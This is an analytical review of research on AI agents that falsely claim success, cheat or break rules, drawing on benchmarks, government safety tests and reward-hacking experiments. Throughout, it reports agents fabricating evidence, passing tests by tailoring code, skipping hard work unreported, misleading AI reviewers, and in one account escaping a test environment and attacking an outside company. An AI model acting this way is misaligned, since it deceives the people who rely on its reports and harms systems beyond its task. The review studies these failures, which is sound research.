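Agents can check their work and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a hardware design reproduce a game console's picture exactly. After real repairs removed most of the differences, the agent compared frame 60 from its own model of the console with frame 40 from the design. They matched, and the agent took this as proof that the design was correct. It may have made an honest mistake about timing, or it may have adjusted the test until it passed.

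An agent can also notice an error and later report success anyway. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 noticed at step 124 that a bill had the wrong date and planned to correct it. The task failed, but the agent later claimed it had succeeded. It had already made the necessary check, so it must have either lost track of the error or disregarded it.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) separates silent failures from acknowledged ones in long coding projects. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and named no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named specific failures but stopped anyway. Agents that failed silently often tested their work only against their own expectations, so many may have believed it was finished. Agents that acknowledged failures did not need more checking to learn that their work was unfinished, because they already knew.

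OverclaimBench is the strongest evidence that failing to check doesn't fully explain false reports of success. An agent's own context records which files it opened, so it doesn't need to inspect anything else. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Losing count among hundreds of files wouldn't explain this, because false claims should then be most common when only a few files were left unread.

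Agents report more faithfully when asked to review their own records. *MCAIR* trained a detector on the internal activity of three small open models and used it to decide when to ask an agent for a review. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average, so the agents often had the information they needed but hadn't used it. The detector doesn't prove that the models knew their reports were false. All the false reports came from tasks with missing files or broken tools, and the detector may have partly learned to recognise those situations.

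### Habit and training

A second explanation is that agents end with the kind of message that usually follows finished work, whether or not they succeeded. In AppWorld, agents built on two of the designs wrote "success" all 2,602 times they gave a verdict. This probably came from the design as much as from the model, since agents built on the other two designs sometimes wrote "fail" with the same models.

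In OverclaimBench's proof-review task, when Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with the faulty proof, some runs approved it and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. These reports also restated that step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The model seems to have described the proof it expected, which would produce a false report without any attempt to mislead.

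On the same customer-service tasks, one model falsely reported success in 13% of its failed runs and another did so in 79%. Habit alone doesn't explain why models differ so much. The models also admitted failure in many runs, so they were able to end a run without claiming success.

Training may explain both the habit and the differences. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A grader that sees only the final report may reward a false claim of complete success over an admission that something is missing. Or the training tasks may be so easy that agents always finish the work they report. Training would then never teach them to distinguish finishing a task from saying they have finished it, and false reports would appear only on longer or more tedious tasks. Whether either process gives an agent the wrong goal is a separate question.

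Some direct evidence suggests that rewards can produce false assurances. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an LLM judge without making the predictions more accurate.

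It is less clear how much of current agents' behavior comes from such rewards. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have taught them to admit that a task is impossible, but not to admit that they skipped part of a possible one. It may also have lowered the rate, but there are no results for the same models before the change to compare with.

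Researchers could test whether grading causes agents to overclaim by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks. They would grade one copy on its final report alone and the other on its report and the record of its actions. If only the first copy learned to overclaim, the difference in grading would be the cause.

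## What share of failures looks goal-related rather than a lack of competence?

Nobody has directly measured what share of failures is goal-related, because researchers who label failed runs have no category for agents that pursued the wrong goal. Records of fabricated evidence allow a rough estimate. Agents invented proof of success in about a quarter of failed Terminal-Bench runs, but began doing so before lock-in in only about 4%. Neither figure sets a firm limit on the goal-related share. Cheating is easier to measure, and occurs in under 1% to over 60% of runs, depending on the model. Those rates can't be read as a share of failures, because runs in which the agent cheats successfully are counted as passes.

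### The missing category

Zhao and colleagues sort failures into nine causes, MAST has 14 failure modes, and Barke and colleagues use nine categories. None of these covers an agent that tried only to look successful or pursued some other goal of its own. The closest is Barke and colleagues' "misunderstood the request", which is for agents whose plan mistakenly served a different goal from the user's. An agent that deliberately left out the hardest part of a task would probably count as neglecting the specification, stopping prematurely or not following instructions, depending on the list.

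Leaving intentions out makes sense because two annotators can usually agree on what an agent did but can't see what it was aiming at. Even researchers who study misconduct avoid judging intent. Luo and colleagues based Workerville on research into counterproductive work behaviour, which in human employees means intentional harm to an organisation or its members. For agents, they count only observable acts, such as disclosing restricted material. Smyth and colleagues also chose a definition of overclaiming that can be applied without knowing the agent's intent.

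Some researchers count "misalignment" in agents' work, but they don't necessarily mean that the agents had the wrong goals. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. That analysis looked for misalignment between agents and developers, which incompetence can also cause.

Any estimate of the goal-related share therefore has to start from behaviour that suggests a goal.

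### Four signs of a goal-related failure

An agent asked to test 50 web pages and report how many it tested might test 30 and report 50. It may have miscounted, or it may have been trying to make the task look finished.

Researchers can check whether an agent's errors go in the same direction across repeated runs. An agent that simply loses count should sometimes report too few pages, so if every wrong report is too high, miscounting can't be the whole explanation. A consistent error can still come from missing ability, as when three models wrongly said on every attempt that two more books wouldn't fit on a shelf. The direction is informative mainly when the error makes the agent's work look better. Researchers could also have the agent count the pages another agent tested, where it has less to gain from a high number. They can't learn any of this from a single run, which is partly why the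 case of the agent that renamed a user is so hard to interpret.

A researcher can also look for actions that contradict what the agent has just written. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises with explicit rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, so it can't have overlooked the problem. But agents also often contradict themselves through ordinary incompetence. Kimi K2's actions contradicted its reasoning in 92% of its failed runs on IT incidents, and there is no reason to think it gained anything by this. A contradiction is stronger evidence of a goal-related failure when the agent names a rule and then breaks it in a way that helps it pass.

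Concealment is a third sign. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. This could be concealment, but a model that sincerely thought the shortcut was allowed would give the same answer. An answer that changed depending on who asked would be stronger evidence of concealment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes something like this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Agents often made excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit, when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, but they were much more likely to act on it when a human user merely hinted that something was missing.

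The last sign of a goal-related failure is working around a restriction. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for what about 1,200 OpenAI agents did in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They should have been isolated from one another and from the internet, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They also escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

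Most workarounds are harder to classify. An agent that uses a password it shouldn't have to finish a user's task has the right goal but ignores the limits on how to reach it. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness". The failure counts as goal-related only if those limits are part of the user's request, as they would be in most workplaces.

### An estimate from fabricated evidence

The Terminal-Bench study has the most useful figures because Zhao and colleagues recorded whether and when agents began fabricating success. They don't estimate a goal-related share or combine their percentages as the calculation below does.

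Agents fabricated success in 26% of the 1,184 failed runs (about 308 runs), which looks like an attempt to seem successful. But 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in, when the run was apparently already lost for another reason. The other 16% began earlier, in about 49 runs, or about 4% of all failed runs.

The timing also supports an intermediate figure. The median fabrication began exactly at the lock-in step, so at least 13%, half of the 26%, began at that step or earlier.

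| Fabrications included | Share of failed runs | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26% | 308 |
| Those that began at or before lock-in | at least 13% | at least 154 |
| Those that began before lock-in | 4% | 49 |

An agent that invents a result usually stops working towards a real one, so the fabrication may have caused the failure in some of the runs in the middle row.

The goal-related share could be higher than 26%. That figure leaves out agents that skipped part of a task and didn't report it, but didn't invent evidence either. Some of the 14.9% of failures that the researchers attribute to ignored or forgotten requirements could be such omissions, since a trajectory rarely shows why an agent left something out. The annotators may also have missed some fabrications, particularly convincing ones.

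The goal-related share could also be below 4%, if most of the 49 runs had other causes. Some agents may have invented results out of habit, because their training data contains many reports in which the tests passed. Others may have started fabricating early and then failed for an unrelated reason.

These figures also don't divide failures neatly between goals and competence. In a run that ended in fabrication, one of the nine causes, such as a gap in knowledge, still triggered the decisive error. An agent may fabricate a result because it can't produce a real one, in which case more skill would have prevented both the failure and the fabrication.

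### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached the question without labelling failures at all. They reasoned that a model pursuing a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a model that is merely muddled should go wrong in different ways. They gave models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

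error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers' main result is the share of the error that comes from scatter, which they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

For several questions, they add up the variance and the error separately, then divide the total variance by the total error. The value is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers are right on average and all the error comes from variation among them.

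Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and four models answer it many times:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| C | 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| D | 10 nine times in ten, 14 once in ten | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.6 | 90% |

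For model C, the average answer is 12, so the bias is 2 and the squared bias is 4. Each answer is 2 away from that average, so the variance is also 4.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3 on tasks that included science questions, questions about AI safety, and the coding problems of SWE-bench. On all of the tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also divided the responses to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer responses were about as accurate on average as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more scattered.

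That is good evidence that long runs tend to go wrong in inconsistent ways. However, larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so the evidence doesn't show that asking a model to think longer makes it less coherent. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the scatter, but agents often can't do this with actions, such as sending an email.

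Hägele and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were more scattered, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error). The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than they learn to follow it over many steps.

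They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. There are several reasons to doubt that their results support so strong a conclusion.

Whenever model C or model D is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer, yet model D has an error-incoherence of 90%. When a model is either right or wrong in one particular way, error-incoherence is 1 minus the failure rate. An agent that cheated in the same way in one run out of ten would therefore look mostly incoherent. The same holds for the SWE-bench results, where the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed. If an agent fails a given test with probability p, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is again 1 − p. It depends only on how often the agent fails the test, so it can't show whether the agent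 was trying to pass it honestly.

Bias can also come from a gap in knowledge rather than a wrong goal. A model with a false belief about chemistry, for example, will give the same wrong answer every time. The measure can therefore classify occasional cheating as incoherent and a misconception as systematic.

The share of error that comes from variance can also rise while a model improves overall. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance falls from 10 to 4, the model makes smaller errors of both kinds, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

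Hägele and colleagues point out the last limitation themselves. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, but they expect it to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. They therefore think their results make research on reward hacking more important. Their findings are compatible with widespread cheating on tasks that reward it.

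### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan directly measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the rate over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios are set in 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

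| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are uncertain enough that small differences between models mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

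Some of this cheating may be carelessness. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that saves programmers from compiling the same code twice. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent may have wanted to appear successful, or it may never have checked who was using the file.

A stronger model might also cheat less without being any more honest, because it can complete more tasks without cheating. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents cheat more on its hardest tasks, which fits this explanation. To separate honesty from ability, researchers would have to compare models on tasks that are equally difficult for each model.

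AISI used harder tasks and found that every model it tested sometimes cheated without being prompted to. It gave agents cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and counted them as cheating if they went outside that scope or broke an explicit rule. The LLM judge it used to review the trajectories probably missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The five models came from leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest models did best in Gray Swan's tests. Neither set of results therefore gives a cheating rate that applies to every kind of work.

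### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's cheating rate can also change sharply with what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and received a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code would fail. An agent could pass the faulty test only by tailoring its code to that test, which its instructions prohibited. The honest options were to submit correct code or report the fault.

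When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, with a label showing whether each had been accepted:

| What the agent was shown | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

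In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received that sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

Lack of skill can't explain the effect of the labels, because in some experiments agents saw the same cheat each time and only its label changed. They copied it much more often when it was labeled "accepted". Adding a line saying that an audit had later reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

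A fixed desire to cheat doesn't fit the results either, because the same model with the same rule behaved so differently. Agents may take the reviewer's acceptance of a cheat as permission. They may even have concluded that the rule no longer applied, which would be a misunderstanding rather than a wrong goal. But acceptance can't be the whole explanation, because a third of agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. Seeing working code also seems to make cheating more likely. When agents working alone received a working cheat without being told its source, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

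Agents could keep cheating after the example was gone. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat the first time, 70% cheated on the second problem too, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

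Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating on the first problem, where the rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but not how often it starts in ordinary work.

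### Why a cheating rate isn't a share of failures

If a benchmark scored agents on Vaid's tasks by whether they passed the tests, every honest agent would fail and every agent that cheated successfully would pass. Someone who read only the failed runs might then find almost no cheating, even if most of the agents had cheated.

On an ordinary benchmark the effect is smaller but goes in the same direction. Take 100 invented runs:

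- In 60 runs, the agent passes honestly.
- In 10 runs, it passes by cheating.
- In 27 runs, it fails honestly.
- In 3 runs, it tries to cheat and fails anyway.

The agent cheats in 13% of its runs. The benchmark records 30 failures, 3 of which (10%) involve cheating. Another 10 runs pass by cheating. If the researchers found those runs and counted them as failures, cheating would account for 13 of 40 failures, or 32.5%.

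Agents sometimes pass real benchmarks by cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched old benchmark runs for successful cheating and had people confirm each case it reports, though its search tool may have missed other cases. In some of the reported cases, agents solved a task with information they wouldn't have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. The corrupt successes in tau-bench are a related problem, but many of those agents broke a rule with no sign that they were trying to deceive.

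Most failure taxonomies cover only failed runs, so they leave out runs in which the agent cheated and passed. As agents get better at cheating, these studies will find fewer of their cheats.

### Do agents try to look successful?

Greenblatt argues that current agents have a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success. They oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they often cheat without making this clear. Greenblatt's evidence is mainly personal experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with reports from other users.

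In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper's results and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention them in its report. These were typically the harder parts, where a failure would have been obvious and a program couldn't easily check whether the work was complete. Forgetting should affect easy and hard parts more evenly. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it usually answered right away that it hadn't, so the information was available to it.

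In Greenblatt's account, agents sometimes wrote reports that convinced a second AI that they had achieved something when they hadn't. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder criticism. Greenblatt found that review scores could be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better but achieved less.

Greenblatt suggests that these agents learned a collection of habits that earned rewards in training, mainly because graders can't reliably check difficult, open-ended work. A model that skipped an awkward part without saying so may often have scored better than one that tried and visibly failed. Greenblatt doesn't think the agents have a coherent wrong goal or are deliberately sabotaging the work.

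This explanation fits the signs described above better than incompetence does, but the evidence is informal. Greenblatt gives no counts, and the tasks were unusually difficult and agents were often left unsupervised for long periods, which makes such behaviour more common. Greenblatt also accepts that it's often unclear whether an example reflects poor alignment or limited ability. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, so it may have been rushing to finish in time. That would explain why it stopped, but not why it failed to mention the missing work.

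The models in these examples are now several versions old. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks that were similarly difficult for the models of the time. Gray Swan's low rates for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are consistent with that forecast but don't test it directly, because Greenblatt's concern is work that is hard to check, and a company can only measure cheating that it can detect.

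Greenblatt and Hägele and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Greenblatt describes the direction of agents' errors on work that graders can't check well. Hägele and colleagues measured how widely errors scatter on questions with known answers, where an agent gains little by bluffing. An agent could easily fail at a difficult step in an unpredictable way and then predictably describe the result as better than it was.

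### How much is the system to blame?

A third view is that the agent's surroundings cause the failures. Cemri and colleagues argue this for coordination failures, and Luo and colleagues extend the argument to misconduct. In Workerville, the supervisor, the other agents and the agent's own memories each substantially affected how often agents disclosed restricted information, took destructive actions or did deficient work. The increases ranged from 21.4 to 47.5 percentage points, depending on the outcome, and the direction of the effects was the same for all six models.

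Vaid's sentence about accepted code also supports this view. A developer who wrote it into a team's instructions would probably think it harmlessly explained the process, but deleting it could prevent much of the cheating without changing the model. For someone running agents today, knowing this may be more useful than knowing whether the model has a wrong goal.

But a model's behavior depends on more than its surroundings. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 the same kind of accepted cheat that most other models copied, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had the same opportunity and apparent permission to cheat as the others, so the difference must lie in the model. This result doesn't show that Claude models are reliably honest. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
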